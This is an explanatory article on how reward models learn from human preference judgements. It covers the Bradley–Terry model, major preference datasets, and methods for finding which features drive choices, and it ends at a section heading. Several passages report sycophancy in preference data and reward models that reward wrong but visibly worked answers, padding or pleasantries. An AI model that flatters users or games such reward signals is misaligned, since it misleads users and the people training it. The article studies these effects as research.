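# What Drives Human Preference Judgements Across Datasets and Domains in Reward Modelling

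## What is a preference judgement, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A reward model is a program that reads a request and a reply and gives the reply a single score, intended to track how much people would like it. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models on preference judgements, which are records of a person choosing between two replies to the same request. They then use the scores to train the assistant. The assistant tends to pick up the qualities people chose replies for, such as accuracy or the use of bullet points, so it is useful to know what those qualities are. They differ a good deal from one dataset to another.

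*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which someone asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The first response is yes, because a hot dog is meat in a split roll. The second opens with two emojis and leaves the question to individual beliefs. A judge picks one, and the prompt, the two responses and the label recording the choice form a *preference pair*. The pair doesn't show why the judge made that choice. A judge who picked the first response may have wanted a straight answer, disliked the emojis, or agreed that a hot dog is a sandwich.

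### From choices to scores

To turn such choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call it the predominant approach. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one response over the other:

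$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to the scores of both hot-dog answers changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices alone can't show that a response scoring 4 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 2 on a legal question.

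The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small addition. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the standard construction, in which the language model reads the prompt and the response, and one extra layer converts its internal representation at the end of the response into a single number. Training adjusts the whole network to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

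$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Each training step pushes the gap towards the judge's choice, and pushes harder when the current scores made that choice less probable. When judges disagree, their labels push the gap in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people judge the hot-dog pair and 73 choose the straight answer. The total loss is then lowest when the straight answer leads by ln(73/27), or almost exactly 1, which is the gap at which the formula gives it a 73% probability of being chosen.

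The formula fits some data well, although real choices can break the assumption behind it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted pairs by score gap and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For reward models trained only on helpfulness judgements, these frequencies followed the logistic curve closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly under-confident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the gap implied.

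The basic loss treats weak and strong preferences the same. Bai and colleagues let their judges mark how strong each preference was, then discarded the weakest and weighted the rest equally. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Starting from the same model and data, training with this weighted loss gave a score of 92.7% on RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, compared with 91.5% for the basic loss. The gain is small, but it shows that preference strength carries some usable information.

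Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of the judges. Developers have an assistant write many responses, then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to make the kinds of response that score highly more likely.

### How predictable are the choices?

Researchers test a reward model on pairs they kept out of training. Pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score, and random guessing gives 50%.

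A second measure, the AUC, uses the scores to compute a probability that the judge chose response A, where A and B are the two responses of a pair in random order. The AUC is the chance that a random pair in which the judge chose A gets a higher probability than a random pair in which the judge chose B. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect predictor reaches 1. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls, whereas the AUC is also lower when a model's wrong predictions are as confident as its right ones.

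Neither measure can reach its maximum on ordinary preference data, because people who see the same pair choose differently. If 73% of people would pick A, the best guess is A, and it is wrong 27% of the time. If half the pairs in a dataset split people 90–10 and the other half 60–40, a predictor with every percentage exactly right would reach only 75% accuracy and an AUC of about 0.83.

Such disagreements are common. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with their hired judges only about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several judges per pair, and classified 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 as showing diverging preferences. They attributed most of this divergence to differing tastes and a small part to carelessness.

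Against that background, the scores of actual reward models look less poor. Movva and colleagues fine-tuned one to estimate the best achievable prediction on their datasets, and it reached an average AUC of 0.766. On the English part of Community Alignment, a large multilingual dataset, its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 68.7% for a model more than twice the size. Two model sizes are weak evidence, but this is the result one would expect if disagreement among judges limited accuracy more than the model did. The choice of questions also matters, because Movva and colleagues had first removed those with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, on which judges have more reason to agree. The RewardBench figures above 90% come from different kinds of pairs, including correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, so they do not indicate how well a reward model predicts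 everyday choices.

### Prompts, responses and judges

Somebody has to assemble the pairs, and Movva and colleagues write that process as a product of three distributions:

$$\Pr(x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(A, B \mid x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(\text{label} \mid x, A, B)$$

The factors match three decisions: which prompts to include, which responses to show the judges, and who the judges are and what instructions they get. Changing any of these can change what a reward model learns.

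Preference datasets differ most visibly in their prompts. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type whatever they like, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports conversations in more than 100 languages. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to hold two conversations on any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. For the safety dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had language models write more than three quarters of the prompts, working through 19 categories of harm.

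The choice of responses is easier to overlook, and it limits which preferences the judges can reveal. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a person who writes to a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both responses are secular, a judge's choice between them can't show which kind they would want. When the researchers sampled four responses to an everyday prompt from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged over 21 models, included any response that leaned towards traditional or religious values. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable preferences*, which a dataset could reveal because its paired responses differ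 on the feature in question, from *expressed preferences*, which are features that do predict which response the judges chose.

Preference labels can come from a language model, or from people who were never asked for a judgement. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score every response. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its labels from upvotes on the discussion site Reddit. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that one comment counts as preferred to another only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer, since older comments have had more time to collect votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), LMArena picks the two competing models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors cannot vote on reputation.

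The meaning of a preference label also depends on the instructions given to the judges. In one half of Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF dataset, judges were asked to provoke bad behaviour and pick the *more harmful* response, so training for harmlessness treats the other response as the better one.

Collecting preference data also involves cleaning the labels. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.878 after the team removed outlying judgements, then pairs on which the judges were still far apart, then pairs that averaged out to a tie. Cleaning makes training steadier but removes much of the disagreement, so anyone studying how people differ needs the individual judgements.

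### A dataset is not a domain

A *domain* is a kind of task or subject, such as law, cooking or software, that a reader can usually recognise from the prompt. A *dataset* is one collection of pairs, with its own prompts, response generators, judges and instructions. A dataset can cover many domains, including ones that appear in many other datasets.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides its data into general, science, code and multilingual subsets, which differ in their judges as well as their subject. Judges of code needed work experience in software engineering and had to check for comments and coding style. One contractor, Scale AI, supplied the judges for general, science and code prompts, and another, Translated, supplied those for multilingual prompts. In the first three subsets, judges mostly called one response clearly better, while in the multilingual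 subset the most common overall result was a tie. The researchers suggest that the contractors may have trained their judges differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of chats, may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. The code prompts came from the same collection and still drew decisive judgements, which slightly favours the first explanation. Anyone who compared the subsets without knowing about the contractors could attribute the ties to language even if they came from the way the judges were trained.

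Ten datasets supply most of the evidence on what people prefer. They vary widely in who judged and how.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they were asked | Where the responses came from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues | US crowdworkers | Pick the more helpful and honest response or, in a separate set, the more harmful one | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters, in live chats | About 162,000 comparisons |
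| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users, by upvoting | Nothing; the label comes from votes and posting times | Comments written by people | About 385,000 pairs in the first release |
| LMArena, Chiang and colleagues | Anonymous visitors | Vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" | Two unnamed models per conversation | 240,000 votes by January 2024; over 3 million by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* |
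| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Place each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | 21 models, up to four of them per opening prompt | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated responses |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Pick the best of four | In the opening turn, three responses from a model told to vary them, plus one default response | 233,319 comparisons |
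| PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues | 28 full-time annotators, with AI assistance | Judge helpfulness and harmlessness, either separately or in one overall choice | Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions | 166,800 pairs |
| UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 | Score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5 | Four of 17 models per prompt | 63,967 prompts, about 340,000 pairs |
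| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | Three to five Scale AI annotators per pair | Rate each response from 1 to 5, then pick one and say how strongly | Two responses per prompt, mostly from language models | 12,000 rated pairs; 7,118 with cleaned preference labels |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Over 6,400 annotators, three to five per pair | Pick one and say how strongly | Two of 17 models per prompt | 40,476 pairs |
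| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | Four annotators per pair | Pick one or call a tie, and say how strongly | Two responses per prompt, mainly to requests from real chats | 10,000 pairs |

The sizes are not strictly comparable, since some teams count votes and others count every pair that a ranking of several responses implies. The LMArena total also keeps changing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a live service that keeps collecting votes, and researchers can download only those it has released.

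Suppose people in one dataset reward jokes and people in another mark them down. The difference may come from the domain, because a joke suits a party toast better than an answer about a tenancy agreement. The domain is clear from the prompt, so a single reward model could in principle learn to score jokes differently in each domain.

The cause of a preference judgement may also lie in how the data was collected, including the instructions, the pool of responses and the rule for cleaning the labels. A reward model receives no description of these, but they can still affect what it learns. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models trained on PRISM had picked up the writing habits of particular language models and tied their scores to those habits.

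The remaining possibility is that different people judged the responses. At an early stage of the HH-RLHF project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so the tastes of a few individuals could strongly affect it. The prompt and responses may not show who judged them, and differences whose cause is missing from the reward model's inputs are called *hidden heterogeneity*. For example, a score gap of 1 may mean that every judge chooses A 73 times in 100, or that 73 judges in 100 always choose A and the other 27 never do. Without the judges' identities, the two cases produce the same labels.

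## How can one find out which features drove a judgement?

Thousands of preference pairs can narrow down why a judge picked the straight answer about the hot dog, which a single pair cannot show. If responses with emojis lose more often than responses without them, over many prompts and many judges, emojis may be influencing the judgements. Researchers can look for such features by measuring them and running a regression, or by tracing a reward model's score back to individual words. They can also ask the judges for reasons, ask a language model to suggest some, or edit a response and see how the judgement changes.

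Some of these methods explain people's choices, while others explain a reward model trained on those choices. The model can score responses using features that no judge considered.

### Measuring features chosen in advance

The simplest approach starts with a list. A researcher writes down features that might matter, measures how the two responses differ on each, and fits a logistic regression. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum of features in place of the hidden score:

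$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_k d_k)$$

Here *d* is how much more of a feature response A has than response B, usually in standard deviations, and β is the weight of that feature. Suppose length has a weight of 0.5, and A is one standard deviation longer but otherwise equal. Then σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the extra length raises the chance that the judge picks A from 50% to 62%. The effect is smaller when other features already strongly favour one response. If they gave A a 95% chance, the extra length would raise it only to 97%.

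Counting wins for one feature at a time can mislead. For example, judges might care only about length and pick the longer response 70% of the time. If exactly one response in each of 1,000 pairs contains a list, and that response is the longer one in 800 pairs, the response with the list would win 560 of those 800 and 60 of the other 200. That is 62% overall, which looks like a preference for lists. A regression that includes both features corrects this mistake. Responses with lists win 70% of the time when they are longer and 30% when they are shorter, as length alone predicts, so the regression gives lists a weight of zero.

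The correction works only if someone measured length and the dataset contains enough short lists. When two features nearly always occur together, the regression can hardly separate their effects. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which studies the choices of language models, warns that weight can move from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better. Controls can also remove too much. If people like thorough answers, and thorough answers are long, a regression that includes length may attribute the preference for thoroughness to length.

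Some confounders, such as loading time, are not visible in the response text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which ranks chatbots by users' preferences, controls for loading time, response length and Markdown formatting (the markup behind headings and lists). Users had strong style preferences, including in length and formatting.

The best-known early study of this kind concerns sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For each of 23 features, GPT-4 recorded whether response A had more of it, less of it, or neither. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did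 only slightly better, at about 72%, even though it had access to the full text.

In Sharma and colleagues' model, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and people also rewarded truthfulness. The model used separate features for beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied. Sharma and colleagues reported the combined effect of these two features because their estimates were more strongly correlated than those of any other pair.

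A weakness of the design is that GPT-4 measured the features. A language model asked which response is more truthful may lean towards the one it rates higher overall, in which case the "feature" partly measures overall quality. The definition of a feature also matters, because "matches the user's beliefs" covers agreement with both true and false claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates the two with a grader that takes the validity of the user's claim into account. In data from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the size of the effect differed between datasets, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate, so the finding is much narrower than a general preference for flattery.

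Other early studies examined a longer list of features or focused on just one. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li et al., 2024) used 29 properties and found that people were fairly insensitive to errors, favoured responses that supported their stance, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) rewarded language models for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from training with a reward model.

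Testing only a list of features chosen in advance can't identify the features it leaves out. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, tried to predict which response a person would pick from length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores given by a language model. Its predictors plateaued at about 66% accuracy. The remaining errors could come from unlisted features or from people who would choose differently when shown the same pair, and we can't distinguish these causes from the accuracy alone.

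### Tracing a score back to words

Attribution methods start from a trained reward model and calculate how much each word in a response contributed to its score, without needing a list of features. The two most common are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, with words as the players and the score as the winnings. In principle, the software adds the words in every possible order, records how much each word changes the score when added, and averages the results. Suppose a blank response scores 0, "alcohol" alone scores −1, "mindfulness" alone scores 1, and the two together score 2. "Alcohol" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by +1 if it comes second, so its share is 0. "Mindfulness" adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2. The shares always add up to the total change in score. A real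 response has too many orderings to try, so the software samples them or treats neighbouring words as a group.

LIME makes copies of a response with random words deleted and scores each copy with the reward model. It then fits a simple regression that predicts the score from the words that remain, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients approximate how the reward model behaves on text close to that response.

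Both methods describe a reward model's score without involving a judge. They also work poorly for features that have no fixed location in the text. Humour, for example, may depend on a whole paragraph. Deleting half of a joke produces a text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so the model's score for that text may mean little.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, applied SHAP and LIME to a reward model for HH-RLHF and showed the results for two pairs. In one pair, a user writes about feeling much better when drunk. The chosen response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. In the rejected one, the assistant says it is glad the user is enjoying the alcohol. SHAP gave "alcohol" a contribution of +0.72 in the chosen response, more than twice that of any other word, but only +0.14 in the rejected one. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model is sensitive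 to how a response frames the subject, and the difference between the two SHAP values is consistent with this. LIME ranked the words differently, with "calm" slightly ahead of "alcohol".

In their other pair, both responses suggest pranks to play at school. LIME's output doesn't explain why the chosen response won, because every word it listed in either response lowered the score, and the largest penalty fell on "gullible", which is in the chosen response.

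The study's headline AUC of 0.84 measures how well a reward model separated chosen from rejected responses, not how good these explanations are. The model received four inputs in addition to the text: response length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. The same model reached 0.74 from the text alone, which is a fair baseline. When each input was added alone, toxicity helped most, raising the AUC to 0.80, and refusal helped least, raising it to 0.76.

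The gain is surprisingly large, because a network that reads the text can already detect a refusal, and the features barely differ between the two groups. Refusals made up 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses, and the average lengths were 956 and 940 characters. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to interactions between features. Their best model also predicted 83% of choices, far more than the 52-billion-parameter model, which predicted about 72% on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. Until someone repeats the result on other data, it is weak evidence that these four features drive people's choices.

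### Asking the judges

A few datasets record judges' written explanations of their preferences. Wang and colleagues collected such explanations for HelpSteer2, typically about 100 words long, and had a language model identify the qualities each one discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of the explanations, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3% and length in 23.6%. Stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour came up in only 5.9%, and agreement with the user or imitation of the user's writing style in 1.4%.

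The judges had guidelines that ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses. The low figures for style may mean that the guidance worked, as Wang and colleagues think, but they would also be low if judges liked a response for its warmth and justified their choice in the approved terms. The order of the responses may also have influenced judges, who preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or judges may have favoured what they read last, which few people would give as a reason.

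People often don't know what influenced them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned its position, and people described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

Wu tested something similar with 50 people who compared AI responses. Four times per person, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus, but when shown the other response, praised it as "specific and accurate" for a claim that the chosen response didn't contain.

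The page showed only one response, so some participants may have forgotten an unfamiliar text. Other justifications fitted the response the person had originally picked, which suggests the person had some memory of it. The experiment shows that people can write convincing reasons for choices they did not make, but not how often their reasons for real choices are wrong.

Wang and colleagues trained one language model to write a justification along with its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The first scored 88.1% on RewardBench and the second 90.0%, so the justifications brought no benefit here. This doesn't prove they were uninformative, because writing an argument is harder than naming a winner. A more direct check is to compare the reasons people give with the features that predict their choices. *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for data science with 2,038 human votes,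 examines both users' stated reasons and measured features of each agent's work.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also propose reasons for the judgements. In Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model reads preference pairs and suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as a preference for direct answers. The software groups similar principles, has the language model judge the pairs by each one, and keeps a short list of those that best reproduce the human labels. This removes principles that sound sensible but don't predict the labels. As in the regression example, the software could still keep a principle about lists because answers with lists may be longer and people may have preferred them for their length.

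In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model read pairs of options and give reasons for picking either one, before anyone had chosen between them. They then condensed these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, had the language model compare options on each dimension, and found the matching directions in a numerical representation of the texts. For chatbot responses, the dimensions included conciseness, structure and emotional resonance.

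They tested the method on people's choices between films and between actions in moral dilemmas. Each participant made 20 choices, and the model predicted each one from the others. Predictions from the named dimensions were more accurate than predictions from the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on the dilemmas and 6.8 points on the films.

Principal component analysis is a stronger baseline than random directions, which are easy to beat. It finds the directions along which the options vary most but doesn't name them. The named dimensions did better than it on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so using them did not reduce accuracy in either domain. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run the experiment on chatbot responses. The 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between those responses, compared with roughly 15% for films and dilemmas, so the language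 model could have missed more features there.

People can check a language model's suggestions about which features drove a judgement, but the wording of the question matters. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts preferences into 21 categories and compares reasons written by GPT-4o with those people select. Its instructions state that most people prefer Response 1, then ask participants to select the reasons why. If participants agree with GPT-4o, they explain most people's preference in the same way, but that explanation could still be wrong.

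### Changing one feature at a time

Regression cannot easily separate length from thoroughness when the two rise together. An experimenter can separate them by varying one and holding the other constant. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023), an early experiment with human judges, used responses generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive responses, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

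Every new edit needs fresh human judgements, whereas a reward model can score it at once. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use this to train a language model that explains reward models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The explainer reads two responses that the reward model has scored, and names behaviours that might account for the gap.
2. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
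3. The reward model scores both edited versions. An explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
4. The explainer trains on the results, so that it favours explanations like those that passed.

In one example, the question was why cattle can fly. The proposed explanation for the stronger response's higher score was that it answered directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct opening from the stronger response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

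Another example exposes a fault in the reward model, which favoured visible working even when the working was wrong. The prompt was to solve 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the correct answer is −1. One response reached 24 through numbered steps and scored 4.8, while the other gave 4 with no working and scored 2.4. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

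He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. On one reward model, both edits had the expected effect for just under half of the explanations (48.4%). The rate was 35.6% when GPT-4o was asked for explanations directly, and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The same explainer scored 32.3% before it was trained on the reward model's feedback, so the feedback accounts for the improvement.

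The method also depends on edits that change the intended behaviour and little else. A rewrite that adds a direct answer may also make the response clearer and more confident, and one could not tell from the reward model's score which change mattered. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on this criterion, although one of them had also written the edits.

### Explaining the choices or the model

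A successful edit of this kind shows what a *reward model* responds to, but the judges may have responded to something else. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping a random share of the labels. When half were swapped, the labels carried no information about anyone's preferences, and accuracy fell to chance. Yet the model's scores still correlated with response length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. It would be correct to explain the model trained on half-swapped labels as favouring length, even though those labels expressed no such preference.

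Researchers can look for such habits inside a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a few active features, many of which a person can name. They then switch off one feature and see how the score changes. In a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, some features lowered the score when a response contained a web address. Others responded to pleasantries, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. The judges may not have intended either effect. For example, if the assistants in the training data often invented links, people could have rejected those responses for being false, and the reward model could have learned to penalise links in general.

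Researchers can instead explain the judges' choices by training the sparse autoencoder on the responses and relating its features to the human labels, as Movva and colleagues do. Developers need both kinds of explanation because the labels show what people preferred, but the reward model's scores shape the assistant.

### How to test an explanation

A good explanation should predict choices in pairs that were not used to find it. Its accuracy should be compared with that of a reward model trained on the pairs that were used, since disagreement among judges keeps both well below 100%. Accurate prediction is not enough, because a feature can predict choices merely by correlating with something judges care about. In the invented example above, lists predicted the winner 62% of the time although no judge cared about them.

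Another test is whether the explanation matches the reasons people give or accept, though people can prefer an explanation that predicts their choices no better than another. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed some participants the model's guesses about what they liked and let them keep or remove each one. On the moral dilemmas, these corrections made predictions of other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate. On films, accuracy was 0.7 points lower, which was not a reliable difference, yet participants clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that used the corrections.

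Intervention is the test that a wrong explanation is least likely to pass by chance, and it can extend to training. He et al. collected behaviours that seemed to raise a reward model's scores without improving the response, such as padding and polished wording. They inserted these into rejected responses and trained the reward model on the new pairs. If the explanations were right, the model should have become less likely to reward these behaviours. On a benchmark of such tricks, one reward model improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

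## Do people reward the same features in different datasets?

People reward some features in nearly every dataset, mainly direct answers and clear formatting. Other features, such as jokes, informality and refusals, help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. The broadest evidence comes from Movva and colleagues, who applied one method to seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. An earlier comparison, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, examined the scale, label noise and information content of preference datasets, but these measures don't show which features people preferred.

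The seven datasets are LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a later release of the Reddit data from Stanford Human Preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data behind Tulu 3, a family of open language models. Most of the comparisons cover the first five.

### How the method finds features

A pair from Community Alignment illustrates the steps. A beginner asks for help building a website from scratch. One response starts with the site's purpose and audience. The other starts with the site's environmental impact and recommends a hosting company that uses renewable energy. The judge chose the first response.

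An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting one set from the other removes much of what the responses share, such as the subject of websites, and leaves the ways in which they differ. A sparse autoencoder then approximates this difference as a sum of a few parts:

$$e_A - e_B \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{32} d_{32}$$

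Here *e* is the embedding of a response. Each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder learns from the whole dataset, and each *z* is the amount of that direction in this pair. Training brings the sum as close as possible to the real difference while keeping an average of about four of the 32 amounts nonzero, so a pair that differs in many ways can use more than four. The sign of *z* shows which response has more of the feature. For example, the pair's value for sustainability is positive if the response about green hosting is A and negative if it is B.

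Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset. The autoencoders never receive the preference labels, so their features describe how responses differ regardless of which one the judge picked.

At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values and writes a short description of what sets the two responses apart. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs where the feature is active. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and discard the feature if even that correlation is not statistically significant. The feature in the website pair was described as "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options".

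Only the last step uses the judges' choices. It is a logistic regression, run for one feature at a time:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma \ell)$$

*D* is 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does. The regression excludes pairs in which the feature is inactive. The length control, *ℓ*, is the difference in word count. The *win-rate change* is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for *D* = 1 and *D* = 0.

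For sustainability the win-rate change is −34 percentage points. Because the responses are in random order, this means that a response that brings up sustainability wins about 33% of the time against one of equal length that doesn't, and the other wins about 67%. The change is the difference between these two rates (33 − 67 = −34), not a fall from 50% to 16%. Similarly, a change of +20 means that the response with the feature wins about 60% of the time.

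The sparse autoencoder matters mainly because people can name the features it produces. On average across the seven datasets, 19.6 of its 32 features had descriptions that passed the test, compared with 4.9 of 32 when Movva and colleagues used principal component analysis instead. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found a similar gap, 18 nameable features compared with 4, on pooled data from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM.

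The choice of 32 features affects the level of detail. With 128 features, the Community Alignment autoencoder found 72 distinct, nameable features instead of 24, but across the datasets, larger autoencoders were no better at predicting people's choices. On HH-RLHF, changing the embedding model or the random starting point produced similar feature descriptions.

### How much do the features explain?

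Predictions from the features had an average AUC of 0.672 over five datasets, compared with 0.766 for the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained as a benchmark. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | AUC from features | AUC of reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
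| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A few features per pair predict preferences almost as well as a trained reward model on LMArena, but not much better than guessing on HH-RLHF. A list of HH-RLHF's features therefore leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from that dataset. The autoencoder causes only part of this loss. Predictions from the full embeddings, before the autoencoder simplifies them, reach only 0.647 on HH-RLHF, which suggests that the embeddings also lack much of the relevant information.

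As a second check, Movva and colleagues used the explanations that some Community Alignment judges wrote for their choices. They gave GPT-5 the explanations for 5,000 pairs, along with the four features active in each pair. GPT-5 classified 60.4% of the explanations as mentioning at least one of these features, compared with 33.3% when they substituted four random inactive features.

The gap is large enough to show that the features often describe things the judges noticed. It doesn't show that the estimated preferences are in the right direction, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction. For example, an explanation praising a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The 33.3% for random features also suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to fit an explanation by chance.

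Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 of the strongest features. By majority, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings help catch nonsensical descriptions, but a clear description can still be inaccurate.

The descriptions are fairly rough. The average correlation between a feature's values and GPT-5-mini's marks was 0.33, and with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass the test. In the Reddit data, for example, a feature described as "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a win-rate change of +29, while another described as "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has a change of −10. The two features must pick up different things, but their descriptions don't make the difference clear. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting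 point and reading the pairs behind it.

### The responses limit what people can express

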